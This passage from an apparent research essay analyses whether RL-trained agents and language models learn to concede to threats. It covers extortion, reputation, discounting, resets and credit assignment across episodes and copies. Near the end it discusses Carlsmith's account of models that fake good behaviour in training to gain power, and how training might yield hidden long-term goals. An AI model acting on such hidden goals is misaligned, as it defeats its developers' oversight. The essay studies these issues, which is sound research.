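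*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can enforce an unfair share of the rewards with an extortion strategy, which depends only on the previous round. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) gives formulas for the probabilities such a strategy needs. With the payoffs above, a player who wants twice the opponent's score can cooperate with probability 0.8 if the opponent cooperated in the last round, and defect if the opponent defected.

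If the opponent cooperates with probability c in every round, it averages 0.6c per round and the extortioner averages 1.2c. The opponent can keep both scores at zero by always defecting, but raising c raises its own score, so its best response is to cooperate fully and accept 0.6 while the extortioner gets 1.2. Press and Dyson write that an evolutionary player, one that adapts towards higher scores, does best to "accede to the extortion". The learner in the running example is in the same position.

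In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents learn to extort, and to give in to extortion, without being designed to. Their agents play 100 rounds per episode. Each agent is a small neural network that remembers the whole episode so far. In half of its training episodes it plays another learning agent, and in the other half it plays a fixed opponent defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of opponent it has and must infer it from play.

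Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. A2C is a standard policy-gradient method with a critic, in which each agent treats the other as part of the environment. Their own method, PPI, trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards. It then uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts the agent towards actions that do well in the simulations. Agents trained in the mixed pool ended up cooperating with each other under both methods, on average over ten random seeds.

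The agents ended up defecting instead when Weis and colleagues either told them at the start of the episode what kind of opponent they had or removed the fixed opponents, so that learning agents played only each other. Cooperation apparently depends on the agents having to identify an opponent and adapt to it during play.

To find out why, they trained the agents in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed opponents. It learned to identify its opponent within an episode and switch to the best response.
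2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing in a way that made the frozen agent's adaptation lead it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within episodes, the weight updates reinforced this, and both became more cooperative.

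In the second stage, the new agent averaged about 0.9 per round when trained with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, so the A2C extortioner did better than it could have by cooperating, while the PPI one got a larger share of a smaller total. The A2C agents were less reliable in the third stage, where they moved towards cooperation at first but fell back to defecting with some random seeds.

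In the second stage, the agent gave in even though its weights were frozen, because it had learned to do whatever scores best against the opponent in front of it. All its training opponents followed fixed rules. They reacted to its last move, but holding out would never have made them change their rules, so the agent had no chance to learn that resistance can change an opponent's strategy.

The third stage is more hopeful, but it relies on both sides being able to extort. In the running example, the target can only concede or refuse, so it has no way to push back on the threatener. Even when both can extort, they end up defecting against each other if they stick rigidly to extortion strategies, so the extortioners in the third stage needed to keep adapting. Meulemans and colleagues had earlier described the same progression from extortion to cooperation in agents designed to influence each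 other's learning.

The outcome depends heavily on which side adapts. Chen and Fu studied the reverse case, where the target's strategy is fixed and the extortioner adjusts its demands to maximize its own score. They describe a class of "unbending" strategies against which the extortioner does best by offering an equal split. One is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against it, the extortion rule above sooner or later leads to permanent mutual defection and a long-run average score of 0, while an extortioner that reduces its demand to an equal share can get 1 per round. A learner whose weights or in-context behaviour keep adjusting to the latest demand can't hold a fixed strategy like this, however good it is at maximizing its score.

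People don't always give in either. Chen and Fu cite experiments in which human players refuse to cooperate fully with extortioners because they care about fairness, even though refusing lowers their own payoff too. But people also adapt to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between people and computer programs. When the game was long enough and the players knew they were facing a program, more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have paid.

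### Where refusal could survive

The prediction that learners give in depends on conditions that may not hold, one of which is that the policy converges. It does in the running example, because conceding loses less than refusing at every p. But suppose threateners demanded more from targets more likely to concede, so that conceding lost 50 + 150p instead of 100. Conceding would then lose less than refusing when p is below 2/3 and more when p is above it. The only strongly ratifiable policy would be to concede two-thirds of the time, at a loss of 95 per episode.

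A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from a little exploration, can't settle on such a mixture. A softmax learner, whose probabilities change gradually with its estimates, can find the right one. Bell and colleagues use a similar example, in which Death goes to whichever city he expects you to be in. When the best policy was to choose one city two-thirds of the time, a softmax learner did so reliably as long as its randomness decreased slowly enough. They also construct a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner never settles, even if its randomness decreases slowly.

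When demands rise, a learner that mostly picks the answer with the highest estimated value would swing between refusing and conceding. While it mostly refuses, with 10% exploration, its occasional concessions cost about 65 each, so its average cost of conceding falls until conceding looks better. It then switches, finds that conceding now costs about 185, and switches back. It returns to refusing quickly because it is conceding often enough to notice the higher cost, but it returns to conceding slowly because that depends on rare exploration. If threateners react at once to each switch, around four-fifths of the threats it faces come while it is mostly refusing. A learner that never converges could therefore do better than one that reaches the ratifiable policy.

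Complete deterrence is another exception. Without the 10% of episodes in which somebody makes a threat regardless of the agent's policy, the threat rate would be λ(p) = 0.8p, and an agent that always refused would never receive a threat. The theorem applies only to states that the learner visits infinitely often, so it would no longer rule out always refusing.

Exploration can bring the threats back. If the learner concedes only when it explores, and it explores 10% of the time, then p is 0.1 and the threat rate is 0.08. In 1,000 episodes it receives about 80 threats and concedes to about 8 of them, which is enough to learn that conceding to a threat loses less than refusing. It then switches to conceding except when it explores, and threats rise to 72% of episodes.

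Reducing exploration over time changes the result, because it lowers both the chance of a threat and the chance of conceding to it. At exploration rate ε, a concession happens in 0.8ε² of episodes, or about one in 12,500 if ε is 1%. Suppose ε shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of episodes so far. From episode 100 onwards, the expected number of concessions in all remaining training is about 0.008, so a learner that was refusing at episode 100 will almost certainly refuse forever. If ε shrinks more slowly, as 1/√t, the expected number between episodes 100 and 1,000,000 is about 7 and keeps growing after that, so the learner would sooner or later discover that conceding to a threat loses less than refusing it.

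The 10% of episodes with unresponsive threateners make this outcome much less likely, because those threateners keep making threats however well refusal deters everyone else. With ε shrinking as 1/t, the number of trial concessions would grow without limit, though very slowly. On the other hand, threateners may not respond to small amounts of exploration. If all of them were like the Alice with the $500 button, who makes threats only when the target concedes more than a third of the time, a learner exploring 10% of the time would receive no threats and could go on refusing indefinitely.

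A language model may already be disposed to refuse threats before reinforcement learning begins, because of its earlier training on text and on examples of good behaviour. Developers decide how many threats appear in the reinforcement learning tasks. If they include only a few, the disposition might survive even though training favours giving in to each one.

GRPO pushes a model toward conceding only when its answers to the same prompt differ. Suppose a model concedes 1% of the time and produces eight answers to a threatening prompt. In about 92% of such groups, all eight answers refuse and get the same score, so the update does nothing. In most of the others, one answer concedes, scores above the group's average, and becomes slightly more likely.

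Under an ordinary policy gradient, with the probability of conceding a logistic function of one parameter, a policy that initially concedes 1% of the time needs about 8 times as many threats to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. A policy that starts at 0.1% needs about 76 times as many as the one that starts at 10%. If threats are also rare in the training tasks, the drift toward conceding could easily take longer than the training run.

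These figures leave out how the rest of a model's training affects its answer to threats. The same weights that produce that answer are also trained to please difficult customers and work around obstacles, and training usually rewards whatever gets the best score in the current task. The frozen agent in Weis and colleagues' experiment had never met an opponent that was learning to extort it, and it gave in because of a general habit of adapting. A model disposed to refuse threats could pick up the same habit from tasks that contain no threats.

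## Would a longer horizon or fewer resets be enough?

Training on separate tasks teaches a model to give in because each task is scored before the benefits of refusing arrive. Giving the agent one long run instead of many short episodes can fix this, so that the benefits arrive while the refusal can still receive credit for them. This works only if threateners react fairly quickly and the learner changes its behaviour more slowly than they change theirs.

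Joining the episodes together changes nothing if threateners read the policy directly. Suppose instead that they watch the agent's answers and react after a delay.

### How long the agent can wait

Suppose the agent acts over an endless series of steps and can receive at most one threat in each. It has always conceded, so threats arrive in 90% of steps. At step 0 it receives a threat and could start refusing every threat from then on. If it does, threateners take K steps to react, and then threaten it in 10% of steps.

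The first refusal costs 50 more than conceding. During the lag, the agent loses 135 per step instead of 90, so refusing costs 45 more per step. From step K onwards it loses 15 per step instead of 90, a saving of 75. Refusing is therefore better if

75(γᴷ + γᴷ⁺¹ + …) > 50 + 45(γ + … + γᴷ⁻¹).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and collecting terms gives

γᴷ > (50 − 5γ)/120.

If threateners react by the next step (K = 1), refusing wins whenever γ is above 0.4. With γ at 0.99, refusing still wins if the lag is at most 97 steps, and with γ at 0.999, at most 980. These limits are a little less than 1/(1 − γ), often called the effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead a discounting agent looks.

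The limit is looser for an agent that already refuses. If it starts conceding, it saves 50 immediately and 5 per step during the lag, because threats are still rare. It then loses 75 per step once threateners learn that it concedes. Continuing to refuse is better if γᴷ > (50 − 45γ)/80.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Longest lag at which a conceding agent should start refusing | Longest lag at which a refusing agent should continue |
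| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 9 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 97 steps | 267 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 980 steps | 2,762 steps |

With γ at 0.99 and a lag of 200 steps, the agent does best to keep doing whatever it already does. A model that starts out refusing threats needs a much shorter horizon to keep refusing them than another model needs to learn to refuse them.

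Long episodes without discounting work in a similar way. If the lag is 10 steps, an agent that refuses loses an extra 50 + 9 × 45 = 455 before threats become rarer. Recovering that takes seven steps at 75 each, so the episode must last at least 17 steps. In general, it must last about 1.6 times the lag. In the earlier example of a threat at turn 12 of a 40-turn task, the agent has 29 turns left, including that one. If every turn could bring a threat at these rates, refusing would increase total reward within the task only if threateners reacted within 18 turns.

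Discounting by a factor γ is also equivalent to resetting the world to its starting state with probability 1 − γ at every step, so a discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance of a reset at each step. Resets come 1/(1 − γ) steps apart on average, and the long-run average reward with resets is 1 − γ times the discounted return without them. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses this equivalence in a proof.

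In the running example, each reset would bring a new threat and restore threateners who expect the agent to concede. With γ at 0.99 and a lag of 10 steps, the refusing agent loses an average of 26.6 per step and the conceding agent loses 90.1. With a lag of 100 steps, the refusing agent loses 91.2, slightly more than the conceding agent, because the world usually resets before threateners react.

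### Dropping the discount

One could also stop discounting. Over an endless life, the undiscounted losses add up to infinity under either policy, so the average-reward criterion compares the policies' long-run average reward per step. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this criterion as a classic formulation that suits continuing tasks and long-running control systems, though it often needs quite different techniques.

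Under this criterion, always refusing loses 15 per step, always conceding loses 90, and the lag before threateners react doesn't matter as long as it is finite. If the lag were 1,000 steps, the refusing agent would lose an extra 45,005 before seeing any benefit. Spread over a million steps, that is about 0.045 per step.

The basic algorithm here is R-learning, which Schwartz introduced. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) explains that it has the same structure as Q-learning but updates its estimates with the difference between each reward and the policy's average reward. An agent used to losing 90 per step would count each step during the lag as 45 worse than usual and each later step as 75 better.

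*Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) notes that, as γ approaches 1, suitably scaled discounted values converge to the best achievable average reward. A developer could therefore raise γ until the effective horizon is longer than the lag, but learning tends to become less stable. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, neural networks on complicated tasks generally train much more stably with a lower discount factor than with γ = 1, even when the true objective has no discounting.

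Average reward may also not be what we want, because it favours refusing even if threateners need a million steps to react and the agent loses an extra 45 million in the meantime. A company that relied on such an agent might go bankrupt before the threateners reacted.

### The last round, and a little doubt

So far the threateners have reacted mechanically. Economists have studied what happens when they reason about the target's incentives, mostly through Reinhard Selten's chain-store game. A chain store operates in, say, 20 towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Later rivals see what happened in earlier towns.

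The store would fight early on to scare off later rivals. In the last town there are none left to scare, so the store will share the market, and the last rival knows this and opens a shop. Fighting in the 19th town therefore can't influence the 20th, so the store has no reason to fight in the 19th either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that, by this reasoning, even a store that had fought every previous rival would not deter the next one, who would still expect it to share.

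The running example fits this game. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the store a payoff of *a* if the rival stays out, 0 if the store shares the market and −1 if the store fights. Adding 100 to the running example's payoffs and dividing by 50 turns them into 2 for no threat, 0 for conceding and −1 for refusing, so *a* is 2. Over 20 rounds against threateners who reason like Selten's rivals, the agent would concede every time and lose 2,000.

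A long episode with a known end can unravel in the same way. An agent that can tell which step is the last learns to concede there. If threateners notice, refusing at the step before no longer prevents a later threat, so the agent learns to concede there too, and so on back through the episode. This would not happen if threateners only counted past answers and didn't know when the episode would end.

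Kreps and Wilson found that the result reverses if rivals think there is a slight chance the store prefers fighting. An ordinary store then gains by fighting, because sharing would reveal that it doesn't prefer fighting. In their example, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep rivals out as long as more than ten towns remain.

The number of threats the target faces depends on how much rivals stand to gain. The Alice with the $500 button demands $1,000, so she breaks even if the target concedes a third of the time. If she believes a target might refuse, she threatens it only when the chance of a concession is at least a third. Each refusal therefore multiplies the probability that the target is the stubborn kind by at least 1.5. Starting from one in a thousand, that can happen at most 17 times, because an 18th increase would take the probability above 1. The target therefore faces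 at most 17 such threats, however long the game lasts. It loses 850 more by refusing all of them than by conceding to them, while a target known to concede loses 100 in every round.

Kreps and Wilson also calculate how patient the store has to be to fight. If its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), which is 1/3 in the running example, an ordinary store shares the market the first time a rival appears. Above that, it fights as long as enough towns remain. The earlier threshold of 0.4 is slightly higher because refusing saves only 75 per step there. It would save 100 if a refusal ended all threats and a concession guaranteed them.

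Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later extended this kind of counting argument to a broad class of games between one long-lived player and a series of short-lived opponents. If the opponents give some probability to the long-lived player being committed to a particular strategy, a patient enough player can't do much worse in any equilibrium than if it really were committed.

Milgrom and Roberts model the doubt in a way that suits AI models better. In their model, everyone knows that fighting costs the store money, but rivals suspect that the store might follow a simple rule of always fighting or always sharing. People dealing with a language model could easily suspect that its developer trained it to follow a rule about threats. Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is worth more when the horizon is longer or the discount factor is higher. With infinitely many rivals, deterrence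 is possible even without any doubt, but so are many other outcomes, including one where threateners always expect a concession and the agent always concedes.

These results assume players who already know how the game works, whereas a learner in the same position can lose its reputation by exploring. In both papers, a single concession proves that the target is the ordinary kind, and every later opponent takes advantage of it. If 10% of steps bring a threat whatever the agent does, and the agent explores by conceding to 1% of threats, it would concede about once every 1,000 steps, and its reputation would last that long on average. After that, conceding is the better response to each threat, because refusing no longer persuades anyone. Real threateners may be more forgiving, particularly if they know that the agent sometimes acts at random.

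A longer horizon can also make the threatener more stubborn. Kreps and Wilson analyse a game in which one rival has repeated chances to enter and might itself be the kind that doesn't mind a fight. Both sides then have reputations to protect, and the game resembles chicken, with each side fighting on but having a small chance of giving in at every stage. Both may keep fighting even if each is almost certain at the outset to lose money in the short run.

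### When the policy changes before the threateners do

The lag calculation compared refusing forever with conceding forever. A learner normally adjusts the probability of single answers instead, so we need to know what happens after one refusal.

Suppose threateners judge the agent by its last 100 answers. The threat rate follows the usual formula, λ(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, but p is now the share of those answers that were concessions. An agent that has always conceded refuses once. This lowers the threat rate by 0.8 percentage points until the refusal drops out of the record, about 111 steps later. The lower rate raises reward by 0.8 per step on average, or about 89 in total, while the refusal itself lowers reward by 50. An undiscounted learner that follows the full sum of rewards would credit the refusal with both the gain and the loss, and would learn to refuse.

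This removes the gap in the policy gradient described earlier. The threateners' opinion of the agent is now part of the environment's state, and each answer changes it, so the policy affects the threat rate through the agent's actions. With γ at 0.99, the credited saving falls to about 53, which is only just enough to make refusing look better than conceding. If threateners remembered 200 answers instead of 100, the saving would be about 35 and conceding would look better.

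A learner that relies on value estimates needs to observe this opinion. If its state description records only whether it currently faces a threat, it can credit the refusal with making a threat at the next step 0.8 points less likely, which is worth 0.8. It misses the remaining 88 because the description doesn't record the refusal.

Even with the full sum, the benefit is hard to detect. The net gain of 39 is spread over 111 steps, and the total loss over those steps varies by about 316 from chance alone. It would take around 260 refusals to measure the gain with any confidence, and the learner would have to follow each one for more than 100 steps while its policy stayed roughly the same.

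The most serious objection to relying on a longer horizon is that the learner may change its policy before threateners react, as with implicit extortion. Suppose an agent starts refusing while the threat rate is 0.9, and threateners need 100 steps to react. With γ at 0.999, refusing is clearly the right choice, since it would still be better with a lag of up to 980 steps. But if the agent explores 10% of the time, then in those 100 steps it receives about 90 threats, refuses 81 and concedes to 9. It loses 150 on each refusal and 100 on each concession, and the threat rate has not changed. If it updates during this time, it will probably switch to conceding before threateners react, so they will be reacting to an agent that concedes.

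Training in episodes partly avoids this because methods such as GRPO finish and score a whole answer before changing the weights. An agent that learns over one unbroken life has no natural point at which to stop and update. A developer could hold the policy fixed for several times as long as threateners take to react, but learning would then be very slow. If threateners took a month to react, 1,000 updates would take at least 83 years.

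A simulation can run much faster than that, provided the simulated people remember. *Friends, Foes, and First Authors* (Bengal and Lazebnik, 2026) simulates researchers who write papers together over whole careers. An author can demand a better place in the author list by threatening to block the paper. If a co-author refuses, the author who made the demand either withdraws it or carries out the threat. Carrying it out destroys the paper, cuts their ties with the co-authors and damages their standing among others in the network.

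Some authors considered only the current paper, while others used deep reinforcement learning to maximize their total benefit over a career. The learning authors did not make fewer ultimatums, but they learned not to carry them out when a co-author refused. As their share of the population grew, the proportion of papers destroyed fell from 12% to zero.

This is some evidence that reinforcement learning can pick up the effects of reputation when the return covers a long enough period and the environment keeps a record of past actions. However, the learners were the ones making threats, so it doesn't show that a target would learn to refuse. The refusals also didn't make ultimatums rarer, probably because whoever made one could back down with little loss.

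### Learning from a life that doesn't repeat

*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an episode as a stretch of time whose rewards we assume to be self-contained. Deterrence violates that assumption, but a learner that drops it needs another way to match rewards with actions. A policy gradient can run without episodes, but its individual estimates are so noisy that they point the right way only on average. The agent has to face the same situation many times for the noise to cancel out.

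Even when an agent faces repeated threats, its situation also includes its reputation. An agent whose reputation changes only once in its life never gets a second chance to see what that change did. The essay similarly argues that in real life, even if situations eventually recur, they may do so far too late for a learner to benefit.

An algorithm by Glasmachers and Schmidhuber tries many policies for longer and longer periods, so that the effects of one trial matter less and less in the next. It still requires the effects of the agent's actions to fade eventually. In the running example, it would work if threateners forgot old answers within a fixed time.

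Schmidhuber proposed another method, in which the agent decides how long to test a change. It compares its average reward during the test with its lifetime average and undoes the change if the test average is lower. For an agent that has always conceded, with a lag of 10 steps, a test of refusing would fail if it ended after 16 steps and succeed if it ended after 17. But the agent compares the test with its own past, so it can be misled if conditions change for other reasons. If threats became more common for everybody during the test, the agent might stop refusing even though refusing had helped.

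Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, studied how forgiving an environment must be for an agent to reach the best possible long-run average reward without knowing in advance which environment, from a known list, it is in. The agent has a single lifetime with no episodes, and the environment's responses can depend on everything the agent has ever done.

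They prove that some policy achieves this for every environment on the list if two conditions hold. The agent must always be able to get back to the best average reward, whatever it has done so far. Recovery must also be fast, meaning that the reward lost in recovering from k bad actions grows more slowly than k. The running example meets both conditions if threateners always react within a fixed number of steps, because the agent then loses the same amount of reward getting them to stop after ten concessions as after ten thousand.

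A longer horizon or fewer resets would not be enough if threateners judge the agent by its whole record. In that case, an agent that had conceded 1,000 times would have to refuse 600 threats in a row before its average loss per step fell below the 90 it was losing by conceding. After 10,000 concessions, it would have to refuse 6,000. An agent that has conceded for longer must therefore refuse for longer to find out whether refusing works.

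Ryabko and Hutter give an example in which learning is impossible. One action, the safe one, always earns 1. The other earns nothing until the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has taken the safe action in total, and perhaps not even then. In some environments it earns 2 from that point on, and in one it never earns anything. To find out which, the agent has to spend about as long on the unrewarding action as it has spent on the safe one. If it keeps trying, it lowers its average reward in the environment where that action never earns anything. If it stops, it misses the reward in some of the others. They prove that no policy does as well as possible in all of these environments.

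An agent deciding whether to hold out against threats could be in the same position. It can't tell threateners who will eventually give up from those who never will, except by refusing for long enough to find out. Neither discounting nor average reward solves this, because the problem is a lack of information. An agent that knew roughly how long threateners take to react would avoid the problem, because it could stop refusing after a reasonable time.

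### What a reset erases

A reset can end the sum of rewards, as in the earlier example of two encounters with one threatener. It can also erase the threatener's memory, so that a refusal has no influence on the next threat. A developer who wants to remove resets needs to know which of these effects is causing the problem.

If a reset only ends the sum of rewards, the benefit of refusing still appears in the data. For example, the same customer may return in the next episode and remember the agent's last answer. A developer could then find the benefit by comparing how often threats follow a refusal with how often they follow a concession, or could continue the sum into the next episode.

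If the reset erases all memory of past answers, a longer horizon won't help, because a simulated customer who starts afresh each time is as likely to threaten an agent that refused yesterday as one that conceded. The only remedy is to change the environment so that past answers can affect later threats, for example through the customer's own notes, a shared record of answers or a population of threateners who learn from one another.

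Work on robots shows that a reset can restart the task without cutting off the sum of rewards. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) trains agents without returning the simulated robot to a starting position after a fixed time. The robot is still reset when it gets into certain states, but the agent receives a penalty and the sum of its rewards continues past the reset. Training against threats could similarly restart the task while letting both the sum and the threatener's memory continue.

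Erasing memory also causes a mismatch between training and use. If threateners can't remember past responses, conceding is the correct policy, and even a perfect learner with an unlimited horizon would adopt it. If people then deploy the agent where threateners share information about its responses, the threat rate rises from its training level to 0.9, and the training data would have contained no sign of this.

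## Can training credit a refusal with benefits that fall in other episodes?

If threateners remember past answers but the developer trains the model on short, separate tasks, the benefits of a refusal fall in the agent's later episodes or in episodes that other copies of the model run. Training can credit the refusal with these benefits if some part of it compares results over several episodes, or over a whole batch of copies, before the weights change. Researchers have built learners that pick up benefits from other episodes, in one case while trying to prevent it.

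### A game against one's past self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test of whether a learner responds to a gain that arrives after it has been scored. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against itself one step earlier, so its reward depends on both its current action and its previous one.

| Last move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
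| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In either row, cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5.

Cooperating in this game corresponds to refusing a threat, and defecting corresponds to conceding. In the earlier example of two encounters with one threatener, refusing lost 50 more than conceding at the first encounter and saved 100 at the second, which is the same ratio of loss to saving as in this game.

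Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, which makes each step an episode of its own. The policy was a single number that determined the probability of defecting, trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. These agents almost always ended up defecting. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the agent's performance, and "hidden" if the agent wouldn't learn the behaviour even with unlimited training. The incentive to refuse a threat in order to deter later ones is both present and hidden in this sense.

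Krueger and colleagues wanted the agent to defect because they were worried about systems such as news recommenders, which can improve their click predictions either by modeling users better or by changing them. A designer might hope to prevent the second by scoring each step alone. An agent that cooperates therefore fails their test, but those failures are the cases of interest here.

### Selecting among whole learners

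To produce such failures, they added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the game. After every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth, including their weights, and slightly changes the learning rates. A learner's score is its reward on the last of the T steps.

Each learner still adjusted its own policy using only immediate reward, yet large populations with short intervals between rounds of selection often ended up cooperating. Selection favours a learner with a record of cooperating because that record raises its latest reward. Large populations are more likely to contain such a learner, and short intervals allow more chances to copy it.

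Cooperation appeared even when selection used only one reward (T = 1). Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favors cooperators here because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its reward is probably higher. In their example, one of five cooperating agents switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, and selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. On the next step the original defector earns −0.5 and its copy earns 0.5. Under the same rules, both defectors earn −0.5 on the following step, and the cooperators, which earn 0, begin to replace them, although Krueger and colleagues write that the cycle repeats.

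They also replaced selection with a second REINFORCE loop that adjusted the policy to raise the total reward over the last T steps. This loop produced cooperation only when T was more than 1, so that the total could include the consequence of an earlier move.

Selection could favour refusing in a similar way. Suppose a developer trains a population of models, each facing its own threateners, who know how it behaves. The developer then compares a model that always refuses with one that always concedes, using one episode of each. At the threat rates in the running example, the refuser loses less 81% of the time, the same amount 9% of the time, and more 10% of the time. Over 100 episodes, the refuser would almost certainly come out ahead. But ordinary training would push every model towards conceding between selections, so the result would depend on how often the developer selects.

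Correlation can also sometimes lead an ordinary value-based learner to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and 10% exploration. In 20 of 30 runs it learned to defect. In the other 10 it cooperated most of the time, and its estimated values for the two moves stayed almost equal, at about −0.07. When those agents defected, they had usually defected on the previous move too, which made defecting look worse on average than it was. Longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same pattern. But every agent learned to defect without a contrived start, which consisted of a false memory of defecting and an opening state of cooperation.

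This accident wouldn't help an agent that chooses after a threat has arrived, because its past concessions affect only how often it has to choose. It might help a learner that picks a rule for answering threats before each episode and scores the rule on the whole episode, even when no threat arrives.

### How context swapping hides the saving again

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to counter the cooperation they had produced. Each learner makes one move in one copy of the game, then switches to the next copy. The reward for cooperating still arrives a step later, but it goes to whichever learner is then playing that copy. Because selection compares learners with one another, a learner that cooperates lowers its own score and raises a rival's.

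In the tests, context swapping reduced cooperation to almost the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of 10 with T at 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped the Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating in every run.

The same thing can happen by accident in a population of models that face threats. If half the models always refuse, half always concede, and threateners can't tell them apart, every model meets a threat in 50% of episodes. The refusers lose 75 per episode and the conceders lose 50, so selection removes the refusers, and the remaining models end up losing 90 per episode. Selection would favour refusing only if threateners could tell the models apart.

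Language-model training moves copies around in a similar way, so a customer who remembers a refusal may meet a different copy next time. All the copies share the same weights, so the policy that refused still gets the benefit, but the training method has to connect that benefit to the refusal.

### How far the pressure of training reaches

The episode a developer designs may therefore differ from the period over which training influences the model. *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, makes this distinction. It defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period is at most six months, because no update can have responded to anything later. It could be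 much shorter.

In the game against one's past self, each episode is designed to last one step. REINFORCE alone trains the learner to increase reward within that step, while the outer loop selects for reward over T steps. Repeated selection could favor reward over even longer periods, because a learner's weights may descend from a long line of earlier winners.

A developer can lengthen this period without meaning to. For example, a company might train five versions of a model on separate tasks, try each with customers for a month, and release the one with the best results. Choosing among them adds selection based on a month of results. If threateners react within that month and know which version they are dealing with, the choice favours a version that refuses, although the training of each version would still favour conceding.

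*Scheming AIs* adds that training whose incentives cover only a short period can still produce a model that cares about the longer term, and that longer-term goals sometimes get more reward. A model might therefore refuse threats to protect its reputation, though training that scored each threat separately would discourage this.

### Benefits that fall on parallel copies

When a developer runs many copies of a model at once, most of the benefit of one copy's refusal goes to the others. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) explains how to credit an action with this kind of effect. The agent in the paper faces naive learners, which adapt to its current behaviour without considering how they affect its learning. Threateners fit this description if they track how often their threats work and adjust.

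The agent plays B copies of a game in parallel. After T steps an episode ends in every copy, and the opponent uses all B records to make one update. The game then restarts against the updated opponent. After M such episodes, the agent makes its own update. Meulemans and colleagues call this whole sequence a meta-episode. The objective is the average total reward per copy:

J = E[(1/B) Σ_b Σ_l R(b, l)]

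Here R(b, l) is the reward in copy b at step l, and l runs from 1 to M × T, so the total continues past the end of each episode.

The gradient follows in a few steps. The opponent's learning rule is fixed and responds only to what the agent does. Meulemans and colleagues can therefore treat the opponent's learning as part of the environment, and the meta-episode as one long episode. The policy gradient theorem then applies with no missing term. Because the copies act independently given their own histories, the logarithm of their joint probability is a sum over copies. Each action a(b, l) therefore gets credit for everything that follows it, in every copy:

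∇J = E[Σ_b Σ_l ∇log π(a(b, l)) × (1/B) × (rewards in all B copies from step l onwards)]

Some of those rewards can't depend on the action. Until the episode ends and the opponent updates, what the agent does in one copy has no effect on the others. A reward that an action can't affect contributes zero on average when multiplied by ∇log π, so it adds only noise and can be left out. The credit for an action in copy b is then:

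(1/B) × (rewards in copy b until the current episode ends) + (1/B) × (rewards in all B copies in later episodes)

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary return divided by B, and the part after it contains the effect on the opponent. The opponent averages its update over B records, so one action changes that update by an amount proportional to 1/B. But the updated opponent then plays in all B copies, so adding the later rewards across the copies cancels the factor of 1/B.

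Meulemans and colleagues compare the method, called COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), with two alternatives. The first credits each action only with the later rewards in its own copy, as an ordinary policy gradient would if a developer joined up each copy's episodes. The second is M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), which Chris Lu and colleagues published in 2022. It averages the later rewards over all the copies but doesn't divide the current episode's reward by B. The M-FOS paper doesn't explain how to handle the copies, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed this rule from its code.

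### A batch of 1,000 episodes

The missing division by B can reverse what the agent learns about threats. In the running example, threateners react to p itself, and a policy gradient can't credit that reaction to any answer. Suppose instead that they react to the last batch of answers, so that the threat rate is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the share of that batch's threats to which the agent conceded. The agent runs 1,000 episodes in parallel at p = 0.5. About 500 of them contain a threat, and the agent concedes to 250 and refuses 250.

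If one of those concessions had been a refusal, the agent would have lost 150 instead of 100 in that episode, or 50 more. The share of concessions would have been 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points, lower. The next batch's threat rate would then have been 0.16 points lower, or 1.6 fewer threats in 1,000 episodes. The agent loses an average of 125 per threat, so the refusal would have reduced its losses by 200 across the next batch, or 0.2 per episode.

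| Credit rule | Extra loss counted for refusing | Saving counted for refusing | Answer it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along one copy | 50 | 0.2 | Concede |
| M-FOS | 50 | 0.2 | Concede |
| COALA-PG | 0.05 | 0.2 | Refuse |

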